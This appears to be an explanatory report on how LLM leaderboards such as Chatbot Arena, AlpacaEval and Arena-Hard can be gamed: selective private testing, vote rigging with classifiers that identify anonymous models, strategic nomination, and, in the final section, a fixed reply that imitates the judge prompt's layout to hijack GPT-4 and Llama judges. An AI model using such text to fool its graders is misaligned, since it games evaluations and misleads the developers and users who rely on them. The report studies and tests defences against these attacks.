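Extra battles make a model's score more precise but do not by themselves raise it, because the Arena gives less weight to pairings it shows often. Developers may benefit more from the prompts that come with these battles.

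### Prompts as training data

A developer that runs its own model can record every prompt the Arena sends to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may see far fewer of them. At the time, the Arena's rules let the developer request up to 20% of the data involving its models. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. Cohere's share of the Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three.

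Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which is 68 times the combined share of Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI.

These figures measure how often the site sent prompts to each developer's models. They don't show that the developers kept the prompts or trained on them. The figures also don't cleanly separate open from proprietary developers. Cohere's page gives proprietary developers' share as 62.8%, but that includes Meta, whose Llama models are open-weight. An early version of "The Leaderboard Illusion" put open-source models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, and LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about whether to count as open models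 such as Llama and Google's Gemma, which people can download but whose licences restrict their use. The May version lists open-weight and open-source models separately.

Old Arena prompts are useful to developers because some of them come up again. "The Leaderboard Illusion" examined 197,217 single-question conversations sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates reduced a month's prompts by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including close paraphrases. This weakens the Arena's protection against contamination, because a developer with last month's data would already have seen roughly one prompt in eleven, or something very close to it.

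To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The copies differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's general collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The judge model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

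| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112% that is often quoted from the study. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the copy trained without Arena data was about 205 points weaker than Llama, and the copy trained with the most Arena data was almost equal to it. Three-quarters of that improvement came from raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 30%, so a developer might not need a large share to benefit. The researchers did not try to find the best mix or training settings.

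LMArena objected that ArenaHard is not the Arena. ArenaHard has a fixed list of questions, and GPT-4o judges the answers instead of human voters. The objection is sound, and the final abstract specifies that the gain was "on ArenaHard". The researchers respond that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but that correlation comes from models that nobody had trained in this way. If training on Arena conversations teaches a model a style that GPT-4o rates higher than people do, the correlation won't hold for that model, and a 205-point gain on ArenaHard could be much smaller with human voters.

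The MMLU results are weaker evidence of overfitting than they appear, because training on conversations rarely adds much of the academic knowledge that MMLU tests. A model could become far more useful in ordinary chats without scoring any higher on it. A better check would have been to test the model on open-ended requests from people who don't use the Arena. If the gain had been smaller there, the researchers could have concluded that the model had learned the habits of Arena visitors in particular. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show how far the benefit extends.

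### Models the Arena stopped showing

The Arena's code listed 47 models as retired in spring 2025. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April. They call these 205 "silently deprecated" and describe them as additional to the official 47. That can't be correct, because the two groups would then contain 252 models, more than the total of 243. If all 47 were among the 205, the Arena had effectively retired 158 models without listing them, still more than three times the official number.

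"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is modest, and older or weaker models could account for some of it. The difference in notice was larger. The Arena had officially retired 30% of the proprietary models but only 2.4% of the open-weight ones, so most of the open models disappeared from battles without an announcement.

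Retiring models can distort scores because the Arena's mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was retired early never gets credit for it, and its old results still affect the scores of the models it was compared with.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulated how retiring a model affects rankings, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind but only 20% on the other. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the task that suited B, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the other. When D stayed for all 2,000, the scores reflected both its early losses and its later wins. When D was retired halfway, D and one other model ranked too low, and B and the fourth model ranked too high.

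The simulation shows that retiring models can put a ranking in the wrong order, but not how often this has happened on the Arena. The researchers chose the win rates, and a reversal from 90% to 20% is extreme, since real models that are strong in one area tend to be at least decent in others. LMArena did not defend the practice in its reply and promised to mark retired models clearly.

### What the Arena changed

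*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations, and the Arena has adopted some of them. In mid-2025, LMArena amended its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to tell all developers, for the first time, that they could test multiple variants. The current rules, dated 30 April 2026, are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
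| Publish the score of every variant tested | Scores of unreleased variants go only to the developer, who may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three per developer | No stated cap; all developers may test several, as far as the site has capacity |
| Retire the weakest 30% of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models separately | Arena may retire a model for several reasons, such as a newer version or cheaper, better rivals |
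| Choose pairings that most reduce the uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances for public models, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| Disclose tested models, retirements and sampling rates | A public list of retired models; no list of private variants |

The most important recommendation in "The Leaderboard Illusion" was to stop developers from choosing which scores to publish, and Arena has not accepted it. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the result. But a developer can still test ten unreleased variants, see their scores privately and release only one.

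Arena has done more to address the part of the gain that comes from luck. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer could have avoided the label by testing 27 variants in three batches of nine. Under the 2026 rules, if Arena first tested a model anonymously, it marks the model's score as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the rules no longer specify a number.

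Arena also has a rule against substituting one model for another, as Meta was accused of doing with Maverick. A developer can now have a score published up to two weeks before a model's general release if visitors can chat with the model on the site. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ.

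Private models can still appear in as many as 80% of the site's battles. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models.

The commitments on data have become less precise. Under the 2025 policy, a developer could receive at most 20% of the votes after a private test. The 2026 rules provide for sharing conversation data with developers "to help them improve their models", with no stated limit. LMArena had also promised to publish, from July 2025, all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could recompute it. Arena now promises to release "a fraction" of its data, which it says is enough for an audit. It has published the code that calculates the scores.

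### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

The Arena was still a university research project when it wrote its first policy on private testing in March 2024. It became a company in the spring of 2025. That May, about three weeks after the study appeared, LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding at a valuation of $600 million. In September it launched a commercial service that sells evaluations to model developers and other businesses. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

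Arena now earns money from firms whose models it ranks, because model developers are the most likely buyers of language model evaluations. Credit-rating agencies similarly earn money from the companies whose bonds they rate. There is no public evidence that a payment has changed an Arena score, and the dispute over private testing began before Arena had a product to sell.

Arena's incentives have still changed. Developers value private tests because they learn what voters like before a release and get the conversations from the tests. A cap of three variants, or a rule that every score becomes public, would make the Arena less useful to its largest potential customers. If Arena published all its votes, outsiders could check that a model's score followed from them, but they still couldn't tell how many other variants the developer had tried.

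## How few votes decide an Arena ranking, and how votes can be manipulated

The order at the top of the Arena could depend on very few votes even if every developer entered one model and every visitor voted honestly. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) at MIT and IBM searched 57,477 Arena votes for a small set whose removal would change the top model. Removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview, swap first and second place.

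One of these versions lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, a later and stronger model, it rated both votes as untypical of users' preferences. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the senior researcher, Tamara Broderick, suggested that the voters might have misclicked or not been paying attention.

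### Finding the votes that matter

There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from 57,477, too many to recalculate the ranking for each. Huang and colleagues calculate it once and then estimate, for every vote, how much the gap between two models would change if that vote counted slightly less. They remove the votes with the largest effect and recalculate the scores exactly. This takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. The exact recalculation confirms every reversal they report, but the method can miss some, so a ranking may still be fragile if the method finds none.

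A vote has more effect when its result is surprising and when the model has fought few battles. If the other models' scores hardly move, removing one of a model's losses raises its Arena score by roughly

174 × p / Σ p(1 − p)

The p in the numerator is the model's predicted chance of winning the removed battle, and the sum is over all its battles. Suppose a model has 5,000 battles and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, so the sum is 1,000. Removing one loss in a battle it had an 80% chance of winning raises its score by 0.14 points, and removing two raises it by 0.28, while the score's standard error is about 5.5 points. If the GPT-4 versions had similar records, two votes could reverse their order only because they were practically tied.

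The Arena has also published ranks that allow for such ties, in which one model is placed below another only if their error ranges don't overlap. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with these ranks and counted a change if any model joined or left the group in first place.

| Source of votes | Voters | Total votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change the group in first place |
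|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-Bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

Allowing for error usually makes the ranking more robust, but not on Search Arena, presumably because a model can join a tie for first place without overtaking the leader. MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions, was by far the most robust for its size. Huang and colleagues credit its carefully written questions and expert raters, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, and wider gaps between them could have made the ranking more robust. The problem also occurs outside AI. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games from the NBA's historical data changed the top team.

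Removing votes at random has much less effect. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100. A few careless votes are therefore unlikely to change a ranking unless the top models have nearly equal scores.

### A near-tie in November 2026

The two Gemini 4 models that led the text leaderboard on 22 November 2026 had been even closer in the week of 9 to 15 November. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Carbon then had 1526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes, and Argon had 1522 ± 5 from 20,779 votes. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in Carbon's four-point lead is about ± 11 points.

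By the same approximation, removing about 50 of Carbon's wins in evenly matched battles would erase its lead. That is far more than two votes, but only about 1% of the votes Carbon had received.

The order was no clearer from fourth to eighth place, where five Anthropic models scored between 1501 and 1507, with error ranges of three to six points either way. These votes can't establish whether visitors prefer Claude Opus 5.5, in fourth place, to the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, in sixth.

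### Recognizing an anonymous model

When a few dozen votes can change which model ranks first, someone with a favourite model has a reason to supply them. The Arena protects against this mainly by hiding which model wrote each answer.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested this protection with the cooperation of the Arena's developers. The researchers collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognize each model, mostly from how often it used particular words. With suitable prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models, in a test where half the answers came from the target model. Classifiers that used only the length of an answer still did noticeably better than chance.

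The researchers then simulated an attacker on about 1.7 million stored votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 dishonest votes. But the model appeared in only about one battle in 66, so the attacker had to start 206,000 battles to cast them. A model in last place, which had far fewer votes, needed only 381 dishonest ones to rise four places.

Without defences, the attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifiers. The Arena already blocked bots, limited each user's activity and looked for suspicious voters, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. These measures raise the cost because an attacker has to spread the votes over many accounts.

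Dishonest voters are harder to identify. The site can compare a user's votes with what most people prefer, but an attacker can hide by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model is absent. The researchers suggested publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who followed them would stand out. Larger alterations made these voters easier to detect but the public leaderboard less accurate. The researchers concluded that an attacker with enough money to hire many voters would be almost impossible to stop.

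### Votes on other models

The attacker in that simulation cast no vote in more than 98% of battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that votes in those battles could also help the target model. The simplest method is to vote against the model ranked just above the target when it faces a third model. If it loses, its score falls, and the target can overtake it without winning a battle.

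Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million stored votes covering 129 models. In an idealized version where the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 votes raised a target model by about four places on average if the attacker interfered only in the target's battles, and by about ten if the attacker interfered in every battle. Even when the target never appeared in those battles, it rose five or six places.

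In another, more realistic simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to guess the models' identities. The average gain was five places for an attacker with the full voting record and three for one who knew only the public scores. The paper's summary mentions improving ranks with "hundreds" of votes, but the ten-place gains took 20,000. The target models in that experiment also started around 92nd place on average, where a small rise in score can move a model past several others.

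One defence is to discard votes against a strong favourite. This reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven, and it would probably also have removed the two odd votes against GPT-4. But it also discards honest votes for the lower-ranked model, which makes an underrated model's score harder to correct.

Fleisig and colleagues tested similar attacks on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. With up to 10,000 added votes, strategic voting moved models up by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had appeared in more battles.

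### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

A language model's rank depends on its opponents because the Bradley–Terry model behaves like the Borda count, an old election rule. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate placed below it. This gives the same order as ranking candidates by the share of voters who prefer them to another candidate, averaged over all the other candidates.

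Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry calculation puts options in this same order if every pair is equally likely to be compared and the number of votes is unlimited. The calculation chooses strengths that make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. When all models face the same opponents equally often, a stronger model has more expected wins, so the model with more actual wins must get the higher strength. The Arena doesn't show all pairs equally often, so its Bradley–Terry ranking matches this order only approximately.

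Suppose the Arena has just two models, A and B, and A wins 55 of their 100 battles. A then leads by 35 Arena points. Now a third model, C, joins and fights 100 battles against each. It splits its battles with A evenly but loses 80 to B.

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 50 | 105 |
| B | 45 | – | 80 | 125 |
| C | 50 | 20 | – | 70 |

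B now leads A by about 48 points, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. If a second model exactly like C joined, B's average win rate would rise from 62.5% to 68.3%, while A's would fall from 52.5% to 51.7%.

With enough votes, this reversal couldn't happen if a single strength described each model, because a model stronger than B would also do better than B against C. It happens when models are good at different things. For instance, C might do the same kinds of task as B but less well, while beating A on half of what visitors ask. Whether A or B should then rank higher depends on how much beating C matters to visitors, which the votes between A and B don't measure.

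### Adding models to help a favourite

Someone who wanted B to win could exploit this by submitting more models like C. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination, and note that politicians in Kiribati, which has used the Borda count in some elections, have used a similar tactic with candidates. For each of the 55 models, the researchers looked for the other model whose copies would help it most, then added up to ten copies of that model. Most models rose one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to fourth.

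The largest gains may be exaggerated, because each copy repeated the original model's recorded battles instead of collecting its own votes, as it would on a live site. Each pair of models had only about 67 battles on average, so some of the results were partly luck, and copying them ten times increased the effect of that luck.

Rankings can also shift without anyone manipulating them. Fleisig and colleagues removed each developer's family of models from the calculation in turn, and found that this could move another model by up to four places. Removing Claude models had the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had appeared in the most battles. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for some of these shifts but not all.

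A developer can also gain by entering copies of its own model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works even if every vote is honest and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. As in private testing, each copy is another chance to rank high by luck. If ten equally good models compete, each has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one developer enters its model five times instead of once, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance of finishing first.

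Here, though, every copy is public, so publishing every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues recommended, would not remove the advantage, but collecting more votes would reduce it. Hays and colleagues simulated the effect, treating Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models rose at least seven places with a single copy. Each simulation drew new votes, so a few of the biggest rises may have been due to chance, but gains were generally larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models.

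They propose making each developer rank its own models and capping each model's score at the lowest score among the models ranked above it. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052. Under this rule, both scores would have stood if Cohere had ranked the luckier copy first, but both copies would have received 1052 if it had ranked the other first. Since nobody could know in advance which copy would be luckier, entering two would not have raised the best score on average.

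The scheme works less well if developers rank their own models wrongly. A developer that cares most about the leaderboard for open models might protect its open model's score by ranking it first, even if its closed model is better. To limit the damage, Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to tell the models apart.

### Choosing prompts instead of votes

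In strategic prompting, a model's supporters ask questions of a kind it handles well, then vote honestly for the better answer. When Fleisig and colleagues added battles in each model's best language, models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian. As few as 500 added battles could change a model's rank. Combining strategic prompting with strategic nomination moved one model up 45 places, although only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten.

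The added battles were also copies of old ones. A language needed only 20 recorded battles to be included, so the simulation could have repeated each battle hundreds of times. New questions in Hungarian might not have favoured Reka Core so strongly. The attack is still plausible, because models' performance varies widely between languages and subjects.

It is also hard to say whether this counts as manipulation. A company that encouraged its Hungarian customers to try the Arena would have the same effect on the ranking, even if every vote were sincere. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by language or subject and giving the groups equal weight, so that a large number of prompts in one group can't dominate the ranking. The operators would then have to decide how much Hungarian should count compared with English.

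To counter strategic nomination, they tested a version of the Bradley–Terry calculation that gives more weight to wins by models with good records. This reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight, but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 to 2.81. They also recommend requiring verified logins and stopping users from viewing many battles without voting.

A larger leaderboard is somewhat harder to manipulate, because the number of added votes or prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to its size. If 2,000 votes can move a model on a leaderboard with 100,000 votes, it would take about 100,000 to do so on one with five million. But the total can be misleading, because a new model's score depends on its own battles. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was leading with fewer than 5,000 battles.

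### Evidence of manipulation on the live site

The experiments with added votes and prompts all used stored data. Min and colleagues tested their classifier on answers from the real Arena, and it recognized each of three models in 22 to 30 out of 30 answers, but the researchers didn't use it to cast rigged votes. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not tamper with the live rankings, and note that their main results assume an attacker can identify the models.

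These studies also do not identify any real model that owed its rank to rigged votes. In a note included in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the Arena said in January 2025 that it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". This covers only attempts the Arena had noticed by then. Min and colleagues found that one of their strategies was hard to distinguish from ordinary voting, so a successful attack might have gone unnoticed.

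Arena is best placed to look for vote manipulation because it can see which accounts cast which votes and how many battles each account abandoned. Outsiders have less evidence to examine, since Arena now promises to release only a fraction of its data.

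## AlpacaEval and the null model: automatic judges that reward length and fixed text

Collecting enough Arena votes for a new model can take weeks, so a developer can't use the site to check every small change. A judge model can compare a few hundred answers for $10 or $20. Three benchmarks that use judge models became widely used in 2023 and 2024: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, usually called Arena-Hard. In 2024 a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question got top scores on all three.

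### How a judge benchmark works

A judge benchmark has a fixed set of prompts, a judge model and written instructions for the judge. Most also have a baseline model, whose answers are used for comparison. The benchmark's software sends the prompts to the model being tested, inserts each answer and the baseline's answer into the judge's instructions, and has the judge pick the better one. The tested model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

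| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-part questions written by researchers | Grades one answer at a time | Average grade out of 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions typical of users of an early demo chatbot | Compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from Arena users | Compares the answer with one from an older GPT-4, on a five-point scale | Win rate |

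The judge on AlpacaEval is also GPT-4 Turbo. For each of the 805 instructions, it gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline therefore scores exactly 50% against itself.

The Arena's developers also built Arena-Hard, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). They sorted 200,000 Arena prompts into 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities it had, such as being specific or requiring technical accuracy. They discarded the weaker prompts and topics, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. The judge writes its own answer before comparing two models' answers, and it sees each pair of answers in both orders. Difficult prompts made it easier to tell models apart. On Arena-Hard, 87% of model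 pairs had error ranges that didn't overlap, compared with 23% on MT-Bench.

### Agreement with people, and three biases

The case for judge models rests on their agreement with people. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with 3,000 votes from the Arena and found 87% agreement, excluding ties.

These averages cover a wide range. GPT-4 and people agreed nearly 100% of the time when one model was much stronger than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close, as they are when a developer is choosing between two similar versions of a model.

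Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's verdicts to raters who had voted the other way. The raters called them reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own votes in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things the raters had missed, or its explanations may simply have been persuasive.

The same researchers named three biases in judge models. The first is *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of similar quality, and showed every pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. When the verdicts differed, the judges mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. A simple remedy is to run each comparison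 in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ.

*Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. The researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They then put the reworded list in front of the original, so the answer made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only two.

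Zheng and colleagues said they had too little data to decide whether the last bias, *self-preference*, was real. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

### What a longer answer was worth on AlpacaEval

GPT-4 usually didn't favour the padded lists, but it could still favour longer answers that didn't repeat themselves so obviously. AlpacaEval's developers had known this from the start. They didn't correct for length because the human raters in the data they studied had a similar bias. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers had a reason to exploit the bias.

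Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a developer could gain by changing the length of a model's answers. They tested each model with its normal instructions, with a request to be as concise as possible while including everything necessary, and with a request for as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates before and after their proposed correction for length.

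| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

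Adding one sentence to the instructions raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64%, and adding a different sentence lowered it to 23%. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored almost the same under normal instructions, but Claude would have led by 24.4% to 15.8% if its developer had asked for detail and GPT-4's had not.

### The regression behind length control

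The correction uses logistic regression, as the Arena's style control does for human votes. It predicts the probability that the judge prefers the answer of model m to that of the baseline b on instruction x:

P(m preferred) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

The logistic function is the same as the sigmoid in style control. The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in strength between the two models, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

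The middle term is the effect of length. In it, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The weight φ_m measures how closely the judge's verdicts on this model follow length. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off below 1, so extra length counts for less and less. If φ_m is 0.8 and the other terms are zero, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's would win 65% of the time, and an answer two standard deviations longer would win 68%.

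The last term accounts for some instructions suiting the baseline better than others. γ_x represents the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ's represent how much each model's chances depend on it. If the baseline is unusually good at code, other models will lose on coding questions whatever the length of their answers. The term helps the regression separate this effect from the effect of length.

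After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero. The length term disappears, and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

LC win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been the same length as the baseline's. The baseline still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%. Dividing the win rate by answer length would not preserve either property.

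The Arena uses one length weight for all models, but AlpacaEval fits a separate weight for each, partly so that a new entry doesn't change the existing scores. A developer could exploit this by cutting a model's worst answers to a few characters and leaving the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% before length correction and 25.9% after it. They added a mild penalty on large length weights, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

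### What the correction achieved

Length control worked well for honest entries. Dubois and colleagues measured gameability as the relative spread of a model's win rates across the three sets of instructions, and length control reduced it from about 25% to 10%. The rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This gain is less certain, because by their own test a gain at least as large would occur about 7% of the time if length control made no difference.

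The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models with long answers fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues found this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the length bias. The long answers could also be an unintended result of training on people's preferences, which tends to lengthen a model's answers even when developers aren't targeting AlpacaEval.

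Even after the correction, Claude 2.1 scored 12 points higher with detailed answers than with concise ones. Some of that gap may reflect better answers, but the regression, like style control, can't separate useful detail from padding.

Li, Chiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Arena-Hard. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. When they controlled for the Arena's four style features, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the normal version's 41.7. They concluded that developers could no longer game the benchmark through length or formatting, which is fair for the simple instructions they tried. The 98.6% correlation with the Arena that people quote for Arena-Hard also depends on applying style control to both rankings. Without it, the correlation with the Arena's English-language ranking was 93.2%.

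### Wrong facts cost less than a sarcastic tone

A program can count length and formatting, but not other parts of style. To see what else influenced a judge, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score across the models tested was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

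A correlation of 0.999 is suspiciously high. The judge gave all its scores together, so a favorable overall verdict may have raised the style score. The correlation would then be weak evidence of what caused the verdict.

A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the top-scoring model in their test and altered one thing at a time:

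| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, with no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in an irritating, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers introduced the false facts by hand. GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim unchanged, and also judged the answers. The comparison isn't quite even, because sarcasm affects every sentence of an answer and a false statement affects only one. But the false statement concerned an important point, such as whether a condition always or never held, and a user who relied on it would be worse off than one who put up with the sarcasm.

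Judge models and human voters both rank models differently from tests with answer keys. Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between HELM and LiveBench, two large benchmarks with known answers. The Arena's correlations with these were 0.68 and 0.65, and Arena-Hard's were 0.40 and 0.51. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern suggests that Arena-Hard's judge matches people's preferences imperfectly and that its rankings agree less with the answer-key tests than people's do.

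### One fixed reply to every question

All the answers discussed so far were attempts to answer the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead entered null models, programs that return the same text whatever the prompt. A person comparing such a text with a real answer would never choose it. (This is a different Zheng from the one who led the MT-Bench work.)

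The first attempts to game the judge relied on persuasion. ChatGPT wrote replies containing praise for their own accuracy and clarity or instructions to rate them highly. With GPT-4 as the judge, each had a win rate below 1% on AlpacaEval.

A judge benchmark puts the instructions, the question and both answers into a single document, and the judge has to distinguish the parts. The reply that succeeded imitated the layout of that document instead of trying to persuade the judge, which then failed to identify the answers it was supposed to compare. This alone achieved a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. The researchers then improved the reply automatically by repeatedly making small changes and keeping those that the judge scored higher. They used prompts from a public dataset and none from the benchmarks, so keeping the test questions secret would not have protected the benchmarks.

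| Measure | Null model | Best verified model, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench grade, first question only | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Only on AlpacaEval's raw win rate did any entry do better, an unverified one with 77.6%.

Length control raised the null model's win rate by almost ten points. The fixed reply was short, at about 205 tokens on Arena-Hard, while the leading model's answers averaged 662. AlpacaEval's regression estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, so a short reply that wins gets extra credit. The correction assumes that the judge is comparing two answers and that length sways the comparison. Here the judge wasn't really comparing the answers, so there was no length effect to remove.

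Zheng, Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two open models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, as judges. The handwritten text, which had worked so well on GPT-4, a more capable judge, achieved win rates of only 2.9% and 0.4%. The researchers suggest that the Llama models were worse at following instructions and therefore harder to mislead with false ones. But the automated search, run against each Llama model, raised both win rates to 95%.

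The researchers also tested two defences. The first was to publish reworded versions of the judge's instructions and keep the real ones private. Text developed on the reworded versions still won 92% of the time under the real ones, with Llama 3 8B as the judge. The second was a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. When the researchers set it loosely enough to accept all of the baseline's answers, it also accepted the handwritten text.

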